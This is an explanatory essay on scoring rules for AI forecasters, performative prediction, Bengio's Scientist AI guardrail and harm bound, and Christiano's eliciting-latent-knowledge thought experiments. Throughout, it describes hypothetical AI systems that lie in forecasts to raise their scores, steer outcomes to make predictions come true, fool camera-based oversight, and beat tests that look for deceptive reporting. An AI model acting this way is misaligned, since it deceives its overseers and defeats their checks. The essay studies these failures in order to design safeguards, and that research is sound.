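| Reported chance of a fall | Score if admissions fall | Score if they do not | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.82 | 0.02 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.98 | −0.62 | 0.50 |
| 100% | 1.00 | −1.00 | 0.40 |

Under any proper scoring rule, a given report has one score for each outcome, so its expected score, plotted against the forecaster's credence, is a straight line. An honest forecaster's expected score follows a convex curve, which for the quadratic rule is a U with its lowest point at 50%. The line for any report touches the curve at the credence that matches the report and lies below it everywhere else, so the honest report has the highest expected score.

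The U shape means that an honest forecaster expects a higher score on near-certain events, which are easier to predict. The expected score is 0.58 for an event at 70% and 0.905 for one at 95%. This difference does no harm if the forecaster can't affect the outcome. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) points out that most work on scoring rules assumes that neither the forecaster nor the person asking can influence the event, an assumption McCarthy stated explicitly in 1956. A consequence report breaks this assumption because its purpose is to influence what people do.

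### When the forecast decides which option people take

Suppose the council asks the AI for the chance that admissions will fall under each treatment, adopts the treatment with the higher chance, and uses the quadratic rule to score only the forecast for that treatment. The AI's credences are 70% for the new treatment and 5% for the old one. If it reports both honestly, the council adopts the new treatment and the AI's expected score is 0.58. If it instead claims that the new treatment has only a 1% chance, the council keeps the old one, and the AI's expected score rises to 0.905 because only its honest 5% forecast is scored. Nobody discovers that the 1% forecast was a lie, because the city never tries the new treatment.

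Oesterheld and Conitzer, in *Decision Scoring Rules*, give a starker example. The best action leads to one of m equally likely outcomes, and another action is certain to lead to a bad outcome. Under the quadratic rule, an expert expects a score of 1 for recommending the bad action but only 1/m for recommending the best one, which is 0.1 when there are ten outcomes.

Othman and Sandholm, whose work Chen and Kash extend, proved that no scoring rule is strictly proper if the decision maker always follows a fixed rule such as "take the option with the best forecast". The decision maker can still get honest forecasts for the option it takes. Chen and Kash give a rule for this:

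S = 2U × u(o) − U²

Here U is the expected utility that the expert reported for the chosen option, and u(o) is the utility of what happened. If a fall in admissions has utility 1 and any other outcome has utility 0, an honest AI's expected score is 0.7² = 0.49 if the city adopts the new treatment and 0.05² = 0.0025 if it keeps the old one, so the AI scores better by recommending the new one. But its expected score would be the same if it reported 0% or 60% for the old treatment instead of 5%, because the council would still choose the new one.

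This makes it riskier for council members to adjust the scores for costs the AI left out, such as the building works. The rule gives the AI a reason to get the new treatment's +2 right but not the old treatment's 0, so a member who compares the two after an adjustment could vote for the wrong treatment.

Oesterheld and Conitzer describe such rules as a way of selling shares. Each share in the city's decision pays one dollar per point of the city's score. Suppose the price starts at zero and rises steadily, reaching $1 after one share and $2 after two. An AI that expects the new treatment to score 2 will buy two shares for $2 in total and expect them to pay $4. The number it buys reveals its estimate, and owning the shares gives it a reason to recommend the best option. Oesterheld and Conitzer prove that, apart from some edge cases, every proper rule for paying one expert amounts to giving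 or selling shares in this way.

The accompanying limit matters more for consequence reports. If the decision maker always takes the recommended option, a proper rule can reward the expert for the right recommendation and for that option's expected utility, but not for anything else about its outcomes. Any additional reward for accurate detail would give the expert a reason to recommend options whose details are easy to predict. The council could therefore reward the AI for reporting the +2 accurately, but not for accurately reporting the 10% chance of disaster behind it. The member who counts losses double needs separate figures for gains and losses, and the AI would have no incentive to get those right. Events that the decision does not affect are an exception. For instance, a rule can strictly reward the AI for accurately predicting next month's rainfall, whatever the council does about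 the water.

Chen and Kash's general theorem shows that a lottery can restore the missing incentives. Suppose the council takes the option with the best forecast 99% of the time and the other option 1% of the time, and divides the AI's score by the probability of the option it took. Forecasts for the usually rejected option are then rarely scored, but their scores are multiplied by 100, so the AI's total expected score is the sum of its expected scores for both options. In the admissions example, honest forecasts now have an expected score of 0.58 + 0.905 = 1.485, whereas lying about the new treatment lowers the total to 0.53.

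The lottery seems to reduce the expected value of the decision only slightly. If the new treatment is worth 2 points more than the old one, a 1% chance of choosing the old one reduces it by 0.02 points. But the council would have to honour the draw even when it picked an option that the AI expected to be a disaster. Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that a firm cannot or will not commit to this, and that assumption seems realistic for a city too.

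A council could also consult many forecasters through a decision market, which the economist Robin Hanson proposed. Traders bet on the outcome of each option, the council takes the option with the best price, and bets on the other options are void. Hanson's method pays each trader the difference between their forecast's score and the previous forecast's score. Othman and Sandholm showed that this method cannot guarantee honesty if the council always takes the best-looking option, although a single expert in the same situation can be paid so that lying doesn't raise their expected payment.

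Suppose the market gives the new treatment a 60% chance of success and the old one 50%, but one trader knows the old treatment's chance is really 10%. If the trader only corrects that figure, the city adopts the new treatment and the trader earns nothing. If the trader also pushes the new treatment's figure down to 5%, the city keeps the old treatment, and under Chen and Kash's rule the trader expects to earn 0.16 for correcting 50% to 10%. In effect, the trader has bet against the old treatment and then made the city choose it. Oesterheld and Conitzer conclude that a mechanism for several experts should not let anyone profit from a project's failure.

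*Joint Scoring Rules* (2024) proposes a different remedy for a council with at least two AI advisers. The AIs' scores always add up to zero, and the council takes whichever option has the best forecast from any of them. An AI can no longer raise its score by steering the city towards a predictable option, because that makes prediction just as easy for its rivals. In every equilibrium, where no AI can gain by changing only its own report, the council takes the best option and gets honest forecasts for it. This result assumes that each AI acts only to maximize its own score, which a council would find hard to verify.

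*Testing Decision Makers without Counterfactuals* (2026) proves that a certain kind of test for decision makers cannot exist when the score depends only on the outcome of the option taken, even if a second agent also names an option.

### Forecasts that change what they predict

Some forecasts change the events they predict without anyone choosing between options. Suppose the AI publishes the chance that residents will boycott the tap water. If it says 0%, the real chance is 20%, but if it says 100%, it frightens enough people to raise the chance to 80%. The chance rises linearly in between, so a forecast of r leads to a real chance of 0.2 + 0.6r. Only a forecast of 50% is still right after publication.

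In *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) call such a forecast a fixed point, and they call forecasts that influence their own outcome performative. They show that the forecast with the highest expected score is generally not a fixed point. In the boycott example, under the quadratic rule, the honest forecast of 50% has an expected score of 0.5, while 0% and 100% each have 0.6. An AI that acted only to raise its score would announce one of these extremes, though neither would match its credence. Because the two extremes score equally, it would have no reason to prefer calming the city to starting a boycott.

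For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues prove that a scoring rule can bring the best report as close as we like to a fixed point if the forecast's influence is bounded. They also prove that no rule can do this for events with more than two outcomes. For two outcomes, one such rule gives an honest forecast of p an expected score that grows like e^(20p). Under this rule, the AI in the boycott example would announce 57.5%, and the real chance would be 54.5%. But an honest forecast of 50% would score about 1/22,000 as much as an honest forecast of 100%, so the incentive to be accurate would be tiny at most probabilities. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, studies a model that also includes audits and finds a simple class of rules that removes the incentive to manipulate a two-outcome event.

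Developers can also look for a fixed point by retraining. They publish a forecast, observe what happens, fit the next forecast to the new data, and repeat. Starting from 0%, the boycott forecasts would be 20%, 32%, 39% and so on, approaching 50%. *Performative Prediction* (2020) gave this area its name and found conditions under which retraining settles down. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026), a survey, states them as

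ε < γ / β

where ε measures how strongly the forecast shifts the outcomes, γ measures how sharply the loss rises away from the best forecast, and β measures how quickly the slope of the loss changes with the forecast and the data. The loss must also be smooth and strongly convex, roughly a bowl with no flat parts. With squared error, γ/β is 1 and ε is 0.6 for the boycott, so retraining works.

Even so, the forecast it finds may be inaccurate. *Performative Prediction* shows that a stable forecast is close to the most accurate one under certain conditions, but *Outside the Echo Chamber* (2021) gives an example in which the only stable forecast is the least accurate of all when ε is greater than γ/(2β). In the boycott example, the only stable forecast, 50%, also has the lowest expected score, because every other forecast makes the residents more predictable.

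*Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) notes that a stable forecast, one that remains accurate after people respond to it, may not exist when people act once a prediction crosses a threshold. Suppose a city tells residents to boil their water if the forecast chance of an outbreak is above 30%, and the real chance is 10% with the notice and 50% without it. Any forecast above 30% triggers the notice and is then too high, while any forecast of 30% or less is too low because no notice goes out.

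The same paper describes a partial solution by Farina and Perdomo, who use a learning method that does nearly as well over time as the best single forecast would have. Picking at random from the forecasts it has made is then approximately stable. In the outbreak example, the AI could choose randomly between 29% and 31%. The city would issue the notice half the time, and outbreaks would follow 30% of the forecasts. These forecasts would be calibrated on average, but residents who knew which one the AI had just issued could predict the outbreak much better than the forecast did.

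### A bound on the probability of a named harm

Under some proposals, an AI predicts only whether a proposed action is likely to cause a harm that people have specified. This requires much less than estimating the expected outcome of every option. In *Introducing LawZero*, the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio describes this prediction as the key ingredient of a guardrail, a check that rejects dangerous actions proposed by another AI.

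A weighted average of the theories' probabilities of harm can hide a small minority of theories that predict disaster, and one of those might be true. The weight on each theory is its posterior, which is the AI's credence in the theory after seeing the evidence. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares the theories to a committee with one member who is right, though nobody knows which. If all the theories were equally plausible, the safe course would be to use the highest probability of harm that any of them gives. Since they are not, each theory's probability of harm has to be weighed against its plausibility.

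Their bound does this as follows. With probability at least 1 − δ, at every point in time,

P(harm | true theory) ≤ max [ posterior × P(harm | theory) ] / (δ × prior of the true theory)

The maximum is over all the theories, and the prior is the AI's credence in a theory before seeing any evidence. The proof relies on the fact that evidence rarely counts heavily against the true theory. The probability that this theory's posterior ever falls below δ times its prior is at most δ. The true theory's posterior multiplied by its probability of harm cannot exceed the largest such product. So if its posterior is at least δ times its prior, dividing the largest product by δ times that prior gives an upper limit on the true probability of harm.

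Suppose the largest product comes from a theory with a posterior of 0.001 and a 50% probability of harm. The product is 0.001 × 0.5 = 0.0005. If δ is 0.1 and the true theory had a prior of 0.05, the divisor is 0.1 × 0.05 = 0.005, and the bound is 0.0005 / 0.005 = 0.1. The true probability of harm is therefore at most 10%, with 90% confidence.

This test is demanding, because for 0.0005 to be the largest product, the probability of harm under a theory with a posterior of 0.9 must be below about 0.06%. In the water example, H4 has a credence of 0.1 and disaster is certain if it is true, so its product is 0.1 and the bound would be 20. A probability can never exceed 1, so this bound would be useless to the council. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this weakness. The bound also requires the true theory to have a prior above zero, and calculating the bound requires a value for that prior, even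 though nobody knows which theory is true. If the prior in the first example were 0.001 instead of 0.05, the bound would be 5.

A second version is often tighter. It ranks the theories by posterior and keeps each one that holds at least a share α of the combined posterior of itself and all the theories above it. If α is less than δ times the true theory's prior, the true theory stays in this set with probability at least 1 − δ. The bound is the highest probability of harm under any theory in the set. In the example, α must be just under 0.005, so a theory near the bottom of the ranking with a posterior of 0.001 drops out. If no remaining theory gives harm more than a 1% chance, the bound falls from 10% to 1%.

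### What happens if the AI divides its theories more finely

An expected score stays the same however the AI groups its theories, but the harm bound depends on how it counts them. Bengio and colleagues allow two theories in the list to be identical, so we can test the bound by splitting theories into ten equal copies. Each copy gets a tenth of the original prior and posterior. The table assumes that the alarming theory is false and that every other theory has a much smaller product.

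| What the AI splits | Largest product | Prior of the true theory | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.0005 | 0.05 | 0.1 |
| Every theory | 0.00005 | 0.005 | 0.1 |
| Only the alarming theory | 0.00005 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Only the true theory | 0.0005 | 0.005 | 1 |

All four bounds are valid, but they range from reassuring to useless on the same evidence. The bound changes from row to row because it takes the largest product instead of a sum. The average probability of harm would be the same in all four rows.

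The tighter version can change even more abruptly. A theory with a posterior of 0.01 and a 50% probability of harm would be in the set and would put the bound at 50%. If the theory were split into ten copies with a posterior of 0.001 each, none of them would be in the set.

The mathematics still holds in this case. If the alarming theory is true, splitting it also divides the true theory's prior by ten, so α has to be ten times smaller, and the copies go back into the set. But a user who does not know which theory is true has to choose α in advance. A cautious user would base it on the smallest prior of any theory worth taking seriously, and to do that they would need to know how finely the AI has divided its theories. If people cannot understand the theories, they cannot tell whether the AI represents a given danger as one theory or a thousand. The harm query hides the theories from its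 users, but they still need to know something about them to set its safety margin.

Bengio and colleagues also tested their guardrails in a simulation of 10,000 episodes. In each episode, an agent chose among ten actions with unknown rewards for up to 25 steps, and a reward above a threshold caused an explosion that ended the episode. With a very small α, the guardrail based on the tighter bound prevented most explosions by rejecting almost every action, so the agent earned little reward. With α close to 1, it rejected few actions and explosions were frequent. At intermediate values, it performed about as well as a guardrail that used the plain average, sometimes better and sometimes worse. The simulation gives little reason to prefer the more elaborate calculation, though it had only 1,024 possible reward patterns and the agent's beliefs about them were exactly those the evidence justified.

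The bound also assumes that the data reveal harm when it happens. Bengio and colleagues consider one theory in which the variable means "harm occurred" and another in which it means "the system recorded harm". As long as the recording works, no evidence can distinguish them. If somebody tampers with it, the data will favour the second theory. They suggest keeping α small enough for both theories to stay in the set and counting tampering as a harm, so that the AI can avoid the first instance of tampering.

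### The Scientist AI design

Bengio founded LawZero, a nonprofit in Montreal, to build Scientist AI, a system that predicts without having goals of its own. Scientist AI's central component, the Predictor, takes a statement in ordinary language and returns the probability that it is true. In an example from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the Predictor returns a probability of 0.05 that it will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030.

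The design also uses ordinary language to make its hypotheses readable. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) gives each latent variable a sentence stating what it stands for, whereas in many statistical models a latent variable is a number without a name. A component called the Explainer suggests sentences that might account for the data, and the Predictor estimates how likely they are to be true. If the Predictor were assessing the new water treatment, it might estimate the probability of "the treatment corrodes lead pipes" even if no document in its training data established whether that was true.

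Most of what people write is unreliable, so training on it directly could teach an AI to repeat common errors. The design therefore treats only direct measurements, proven theorems and the outputs of executed code as facts. It records almost everything else as a statement somebody made, with the source and date. For example, "The treatment is safe" on a manufacturer's website becomes "the manufacturer stated that the treatment is safe", which is true even if the treatment is dangerous. The Explainer must include "the treatment is safe" among the possible explanations for the manufacturer's statement. This trains the Predictor to estimate whether the claim is true, as well as whether somebody would make it.

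LawZero uses a footballer to explain why training must ignore the effects of predictions. A Brazilian player who wants to predict the World Cup accurately could forecast that Brazil will lose, then play badly to make the forecast come true. To avoid this incentive, the developers train the Predictor only on a fixed set of past data and never reward it for what happens after it answers. This would remove the reason to announce 0% or 100% in the boycott example, because no future boycott could affect the Predictor's training score.

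The Predictor's answers could still affect the world, so a separate program selects which answer to release. The program searches for an answer that the Predictor would still give if that answer were published, which is again a fixed point. If there are several, the program can select the one with the lowest predicted risk of harm. If there are none, as with the boil-water notice, it can release the answer that comes closest to being a fixed point.

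Before releasing an answer, the program uses the Predictor to estimate the probability of a named harm if it gives the answer and if it gives none. It converts both probabilities to log-odds, ln(p / (1 − p)), and withholds the answer if giving it would raise the log-odds by at least a threshold amount. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether certain steps would produce at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. The Predictor estimates a 55% chance that they would, but a 30% risk that releasing this figure would lead to harm, so the user gets no prediction. If the risk without an answer were 1%, the increase in log-odds would be about 3.7.

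Measuring risk in log-odds gives more weight to changes in very small probabilities than to changes near 50%. A rise in risk from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 is an increase of 2.3, while a rise from 50% to 60% is an increase of only 0.4. With a threshold of 1, the program would withhold an answer in the first case and release it in the second, although the second adds over a hundred times as much probability of harm. This may suit catastrophes that are normally very unlikely, but it would be strange for common illnesses.

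The comparison also assumes that silence is the safe choice. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge this and call for separate analysis where abstaining carries risks. The water decision needs such analysis because keeping the old treatment might make people ill. The query also leaves out benefits, so the council can use it to rule out an option but not to decide which of two acceptable options is better.

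### The 2026 safety theorem

Training never produces a perfect Predictor, and some imperfect ones might underestimate harm often enough to let a disaster through. Bengio and colleagues call a Predictor dangerous if using it with the guardrail would raise the log-odds of the named harm by more than a set limit, compared with never answering. They group Predictors into bands with similar training loss and prove that, at every step of training,

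P(the Predictor is dangerous) ≤ C × R

R is the largest fraction of dangerous Predictors in any band before training. C limits how much training can increase that fraction within a band. If one in a million Predictors were dangerous in the worst band and training could multiply this by at most 100, the probability of ending up with a dangerous one would be at most 1 in 10,000.

The proof takes only a few lines because the theorem assumes most of what a sceptic would question. It assumes that a finite C exists, and that training never reaches a kind of Predictor that had no chance of appearing at the start. The result is useful only if C and R are both small. The argument for a small C is that training never rewards a Predictor for the effects of its answers, so it should not favour dangerous Predictors. The argument for a small R is that causing a serious harm takes many coordinated errors.

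Bengio and colleagues illustrate how rare such coordination could be by imagining the Predictor guarding a mental-health chatbot. Harming 100 users might require 100 wrong safety judgments about each of them. If 1% of Predictors made any given error, and the errors were independent, the fraction making all 10,000 would be 10^−20,000. They stress that this is only an illustration, and the result depends heavily on independence. If the Predictor misunderstood what counts as harm, that single mistake could produce all 10,000 errors, and the fraction might be closer to 1% than to 10^−20,000. They reply that a misunderstanding that happened to favour the harm would also be rare and would tend to conflict with the rest of what the Predictor has learned, but they have not established this for any specific case.

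Neither C nor R can be calculated in practice. Researchers could disprove a claim that R is small by finding many dangerous Predictors in one band, but failing to find them would not prove the claim. The theorem also defines danger relative to the ideal credences that the training data support, not the actual state of the world. If the data contained no evidence of the disaster in H4, a Predictor could miss it completely without counting as dangerous. Even with ideal credences, many answers that each added an acceptable risk could together add too much, so developers have to check or assume that this does not happen.

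### Withheld knowledge, shifting meanings and the definition of harm

In *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, Bengio (2025) concedes that a Scientist AI may know that something is true and answer only that it is unsure. The design therefore does not solve eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI to report what it knows. Bengio claims that a confident answer can be trusted, at least as data and computing power grow without limit. This could be enough for safety, since people can refuse any action that the AI does not confidently call safe.

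It is rarely certain whether a future harm will occur, so the AI usually cannot call a statement about it true or false. Bengio proposes asking about the probability instead. "The probability of harm is between 0.90 and 0.95" is either true or false given the data and the AI's starting assumptions. The council could ask whether the probability is below 1% and treat anything but a confident yes as a no. If the AI often withheld an answer, the council would reject many good options without knowing why.

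The other concession is that the meaning of the latent variables might drift away from the sentences that name them. Bengio said this when asked which part of the programme might prove hardest, and he said it could not be ruled out completely. The 2026 paper argues that drift is unlikely because a sentence has to fit its paraphrases, translations, contradictions and related measurements, and a hidden meaning would make the data harder to explain. Bengio also suggests tests that compare the AI's use of words with an ordinary language model's. Such tests seem promising for "hospital admission", but they would be much less informative about whether "harm" covers a change in people's bodies that nobody has ever described, because an ordinary model has no established usage to compare.

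Someone also has to define "harm". Bengio regards this as a social choice, ideally a democratic one, with people setting the red lines. The 2026 paper leaves the definition of the harmful event to the system's designers and calls the choice a very difficult normative question. It adds that a definition a powerful AI couldn't exploit would arguably solve the whole problem of aligning AI with human values, but maintains that the guardrail can work with a less perfect one. If the definition is ambiguous, the AI can assign probabilities to several readings and abstain if a plausible reading makes an answer dangerous.

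A definition of harm based on diagnosed illness would be easy to check, but it would miss the same harms as a score built from diagnoses. The council could instead define harm as any change that residents would object to if they understood it. That definition might cover the disaster in H4, but the AI would have to work out what residents would think about something they cannot picture, and the council could not check its answer.

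## Thought experiments about harms people have no concepts for

People have no record of past harms they could not picture, so they cannot test an AI's reports about such harms against experience. Researchers have mostly used thought experiments instead, imagining an AI in some detail and looking for ways its reports could go wrong. Many of the best-developed examples come from Paul Christiano, founder of the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit that studies how to make advanced AI act as people intend.

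### Two models of the same world

In a model that Christiano described in 2021, a person and an AI watch the same world through the same sensors, such as cameras. Each has a list of the ways events could unfold, with a probability for every entry and a rule for what the sensors would show if it happened. But the two lists use different categories. The person's list might describe solid objects moving around a room, while the AI's describes small pieces of matter that join and separate.

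To answer a question such as "How many trees are in the garden?", the AI needs a map from its own model to the person's, which Christiano calls c. The map might gather pieces of matter into objects, or sort plants the way people sort them. The AI can then work out what is happening in its own terms, translate the result, and answer from the translation:

intended answer = Answer( question, c( what the AI infers from the sensors ) )

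Like any coarse-graining, the map loses information. Suppose the AI's model includes bacteria and the person's does not. The map then drops all information about which bacteria live where. The person learns that Alice is sick, and that sickness comes and goes unpredictably. Someone who lacked even the concept of sickness would learn only that Alice coughs a lot, for no apparent reason.

In Christiano's more worrying case, an AI's plan includes building tiny machines of a kind people have never imagined. In the translated version of the future, people go about their lives and seem to be in charge, but in the AI's own model, the machines could overpower them at any time, and computers built from the machines already decide what happens. If somebody asked, "Are we in control?", the AI could apply the translation faithfully and still answer yes.

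### Why causes that nobody understands may not matter

Christiano at first expected this to be a severe problem, but came to think it probably is not, unless something else goes wrong first. Like defenders of consequence reports, he reasons that events people cannot understand cause trouble only through consequences they can understand. Bacteria, for example, matter because they make people ill and can kill them. Someone who knew the chance of dying under each option could choose well without knowing what bacteria are.

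The tiny machines are a harder case because they could interfere with how people judge consequences. Suppose they slightly bias events in the brain that people regard as random, so that their victims eventually choose to make more paperclips. No single event looks odd, and nobody could understand an explanation of the machines. But the AI could report that these supposedly random events all push people towards paperclips. Anyone who trusted their own thinking because they assumed the randomness was harmless would understand that report and want to hear it.

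One objection is that the damage might take decades, while the AI looks only a few weeks ahead. Christiano replies that an AI that deliberately causes such damage, or can prevent it, must be reasoning about the long term in some abstract way. People need an honest version of that reasoning, which is about paperclips or power, but they don't need the details of the machines. If computers made of tiny machines did the reasoning instead, the AI would have to simulate those computers or reason about what they would do, and people could ask it for that knowledge.

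This reply is weaker for unintended damage, such as a side effect that appears after 40 years and that the AI had no reason to foresee. But that would be a forecasting failure, and reporting credences would be just as vulnerable to it as reporting consequences.

The argument also requires people to have help from AI about as capable as any AI working against them. They must be able to stay safe and think clearly while their AI keeps their options open, so that they can eventually learn about the machines and correct earlier mistakes. Christiano calls the conclusion tentative and says he is far from confident in it.

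### An AI that reports what the cameras suggest

Christiano is more worried that the AI might never use the map at all. It could predict what the cameras will show and then work out what a person would believe after watching:

imitated answer = Answer( question, what a person would infer from the sensors )

An AI might learn this answer more easily than the intended one, because it needs a model of the person but no dictionary between the two models. The two answers agree as long as the cameras show what is happening, but they differ if the tiny machines tamper with the cameras or build a fake scene in front of them.

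In 2020, Christiano introduced the term "inaccessible information" for a related problem. A fact is accessible if people can check it, or if an AI that learns to report checkable facts would also report this one correctly. People can check what Alice says, but her thoughts may be inaccessible even if an AI models them to predict her words. Similarly, people can read their bank statements, but these may not show how much money they could really spend.

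*Reply to Paul Christiano on Inaccessible Information* illustrates the problem through a hypothetical society that has machine learning but has never discovered Newtonian mechanics. The society trains a network on a few hundred days of planetary positions, and the network accurately predicts positions many days ahead. Anyone can check these predictions by looking at the sky, but the predictions do not explain what keeps the planets moving.

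That hardly matters to someone who only wants to know where Mars will be. Similarly, someone who cared only about living longer, and could check forecasts of lifespan, could just ask the AI which action leads to the longest life. Christiano doubts that people's concerns are usually so easy to measure. For example, people want others to be happy, not just to smile on camera. He compares relying on checkable measures to running a company only on quick tests of easily measured results. Such a company would erode everything it didn't measure, including its customers' goodwill and the quality of its code.

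In *Eliciting latent knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) turned the problem into a test for training methods. In their example, an AI protects a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The AI predicts what the camera will show after each possible sequence of actions and carries out the sequence whose video people like best. Many sequences are too complicated for people to follow. One of them might swap the diamond for a fake, or let a thief take it after putting a picture in front of the camera. The predicted video would then be accurate even though the diamond was gone.

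Success at predicting observable events therefore does not rule out the problem. If the AI predicted a thousand videos correctly, its owners would know that it was good at predicting videos, but they would have seen the same record if the AI had tampered with the camera every time. A council that checks an AI's forecasts of hospital admissions faces a milder version of this problem, because the AI could also get those right by foreseeing that somebody will falsify the records.

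The AI can predict what a tampered camera will show only if its model represents the tampering somehow. Christiano and colleagues therefore propose a reporter, an added part of the AI that uses its internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" People train the reporter on cases where they are sure of the answer. Two different reporters would get all of those cases right. A "direct translator" would use the map c, while a "human simulator" would work out what a person would believe after seeing the video. If people made predictable mistakes in their training answers, the human simulator would score higher, because it would copy the mistakes.

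Christiano and colleagues look for a solution through a game in which one side proposes a training method and the other invents a case where it fails. Adding cameras may help, but the AI could search for plans that fool all of them. Penalising complicated reporters fails if the AI's model is large enough, because the dictionary grows with that model while the human simulator needs only a model of a person.

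A more promising idea is to compare the reporter's answers across many cases. Suppose a robber will take the diamond unless the vault stops them, and an innocent-looking action, X, is the first step in tampering with the camera. After X, the AI gives tampering a 49% chance and a successful defence a 1% chance, so it expects the diamond to look safe about half the time. A person who sees nothing special in X would give each a 1% chance. The direct translator would report 49% and 1%. The human simulator would have to explain in human terms why the diamond looks safe so often, and because a person finds the two explanations equally likely, it would report about 25% for each. It would also report both together in less than 1% of cases, although independent events with those probabilities would coincide about 6% of the time.

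People could notice that pattern without understanding X. However, Christiano and colleagues describe a reporter that would beat this test by searching its own answers for suspicious patterns and changing the answers to remove them.

They hoped that by the end of 2022 researchers would have made significant progress towards a solution, or would at least see clearly why the problem is hard. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) later gave one reason why it is hard. The paper defines an honest answer as the one that the AI itself considers most probable, and supposes that an evaluator rewards answers that match the evaluator's own best guess. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that an AI can learn to predict, every AI that always earns the highest possible reward will imitate the evaluator.

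Perfect feedback does not solve the problem either. Suppose an engineer labels pieces of code as correct or faulty and gets every label right during training. An AI that learned to recognise correct code and an AI that learned to predict the engineer's labels would behave identically in training, and would differ only later, on code with a fault too subtle for the engineer to see. Friedl and colleagues prove that if a training method does not favour any one AI among those that perform equally well in training, it may produce the one that predicts the engineer's labels.

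The theorem does not show how likely this is, and it leaves room for methods that look inside the AI instead of judging only its answers. The paper assumes that the AI and its developers share all the same concepts. This assumption strengthens the result, because it means that even an AI with no illegible hypotheses could learn to report what people would believe. Friedl and colleagues say their results also apply to systems without goals, such as Scientist AI.

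### Asking only what people already understand

In their appendices, Christiano and colleagues argue that people may need much less from an AI than a full account of what it knows. In the limited version, which they call narrow elicitation, the AI only has to answer questions that people already understand and whose right answer would be clear to anyone who knew the facts. It doesn't have to teach anyone new concepts.

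The purpose is to find out why things look normal. If a camera shows healthy people living ordinary lives, the usual explanation is that they are healthy and the camera works. But the camera might be pointing at a film, the people might be actors or lifelike robots, or tiny computers might be controlling some of their neurons. A good report must distinguish the usual explanation from all the others, even if it describes the others only as "something you would not understand".

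Christiano and colleagues use two questions to a man named Bob to show when an AI may give the ordinary human explanation for an event. Alice asks Bob to pick a random number between 1 and 10, and he picks 7 because tiny machines in his brain altered the electrical field around a neuron. Christiano and colleagues would accept the AI's answer that the choice was random, because people have no better explanation for such choices. Alice then asks for the capital of France, and Bob answers, "Paris." People do have an explanation for this answer, which is that Bob once learned it and is being honest. If a machine has replaced the relevant part of Bob's brain and produces the word itself, the AI's report that Bob learned the answer in school would be plainly false.

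A question can also have a useful answer when the theory behind it is wrong. Suppose people believe that miasma, or bad air, causes flu, and ten guests fall ill after a party. If a virus spread among them, the AI should report that there was miasma, because people have been using the word for something real. If someone poisoned them, it should report that there was no miasma. Christiano and colleagues admit that the boundaries are fuzzy in such cases.

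Narrow elicitation therefore lets an AI describe as random anything that people regard as random. Altering one choice of number does no harm, but someone who could alter many small choices might change the course of a person's life. The proposed response to this danger is to have people judge only the near future and to compare many possible futures.

### Leaving hard questions to one's future self

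The question "How good are the consequences of this action?" is too broad for narrow elicitation, because the consequences might include new forms of life whose moral value nobody today could assess. Christiano and colleagues suggest that a person should instead judge only what happens to them over the next 24 hours or so. The AI describes several possible versions of the person tomorrow, perhaps one who has eaten and one who has missed a meal, and the person chooses which version should decide what happens next. They could also choose somebody else whose judgment they trust more.

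The AI then predicts whom tomorrow's version would choose, whom that successor would choose, and so on. After many steps, the last person in the sequence rates the action the AI is considering today. If all goes well, this person has had time to learn about what today's person could not understand.

This seems to require impossibly detailed predictions about distant successors. Christiano and colleagues reply that the AI needs to know very little about what those people will want. It has to keep people safe, gain resources useful for almost any purpose, and wait for instructions. The plan assumes that an AI can keep people safe fairly easily and without losing to less careful competitors.

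Small mistakes could also accumulate. If each daily handover had a 1 in 10,000 chance of going badly wrong, the chance of at least one failure would reach 50% after about 19 years. Christiano and colleagues accept this kind of risk because people already face it without AI, whenever what they do today affects who they will be tomorrow. That comparison is fair only if AI does not greatly increase the daily risk, for instance by giving someone new ways to influence people.

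### An advertisement that changes what people want

Suppose a brilliant marketer who wants more paperclips in the world chooses a ten-second advertisement for one particular viewer. Five years later, the viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes their time to making them. Nothing seemed wrong on any day in between. If an AI judged the outcome by the viewer's later opinion, it would conclude that everything had gone well and might help make more paperclips.

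Christiano and colleagues propose averaging over futures that looked equally good in advance. Before watching, the viewer had no strong preference among the many advertisements they might have seen. Suppose there were 1,000 of these, and only the marketer's would make the viewer love paperclips. The scores in the table are invented.

| Outcome | Score from the 999 other future selves | Score from the one who saw the marketer's advertisement | Average |
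|---|---|---|---|
| A world full of paperclips | 0 | 100 | 0.1 |
| An ordinary life | 60 | 0 | 59.94 |

The ordinary life is clearly preferable. Nobody has to explain how the advertisement works or even recognize it as manipulative, because manipulation is revealed by its result, a conclusion the viewer would rarely reach otherwise.

In their own counterexample, people can think clearly only in something like today's atmosphere, and any other mixture of gases drives them mad too slowly for an observer to notice. If the AI imagined 1,000 atmospheres and only one kept people sane, the average would favour the opinions of people driven mad by the other 999. The calculation cannot distinguish a rare trick from a rare condition that people need in order to think.

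Christiano and colleagues would therefore let the AI overrule the average in favour of conditions like the ones people are adapted to. They do not want it to favour whatever would happen by default, because someone like the marketer may have arranged that. The AI would then have to either judge which changes to people's surroundings could disturb their thinking or keep changes slow and cautious.

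They leave several other steps open. The AI would need to predict what the viewer would have thought after seeing other advertisements, and what the marketer might have done differently. They consider it plausible but far from certain that the AI could answer such questions if it knows only in a general way that the marketer exists. They also do not settle how to combine the opinions of future selves who disagree. An AI might also win approval by making future people easy to please. To prevent this, they would have people in one possible future judge another, but these judges might want different things from the people they are judging for.

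People also can't check the averages, because at most one of the 1,000 futures will happen, and it will take five years. A human simulator could report whatever averages people would find believable, so the remedy works only if there is already a way to train an honest reporter.

### Values that depend on people's own concepts

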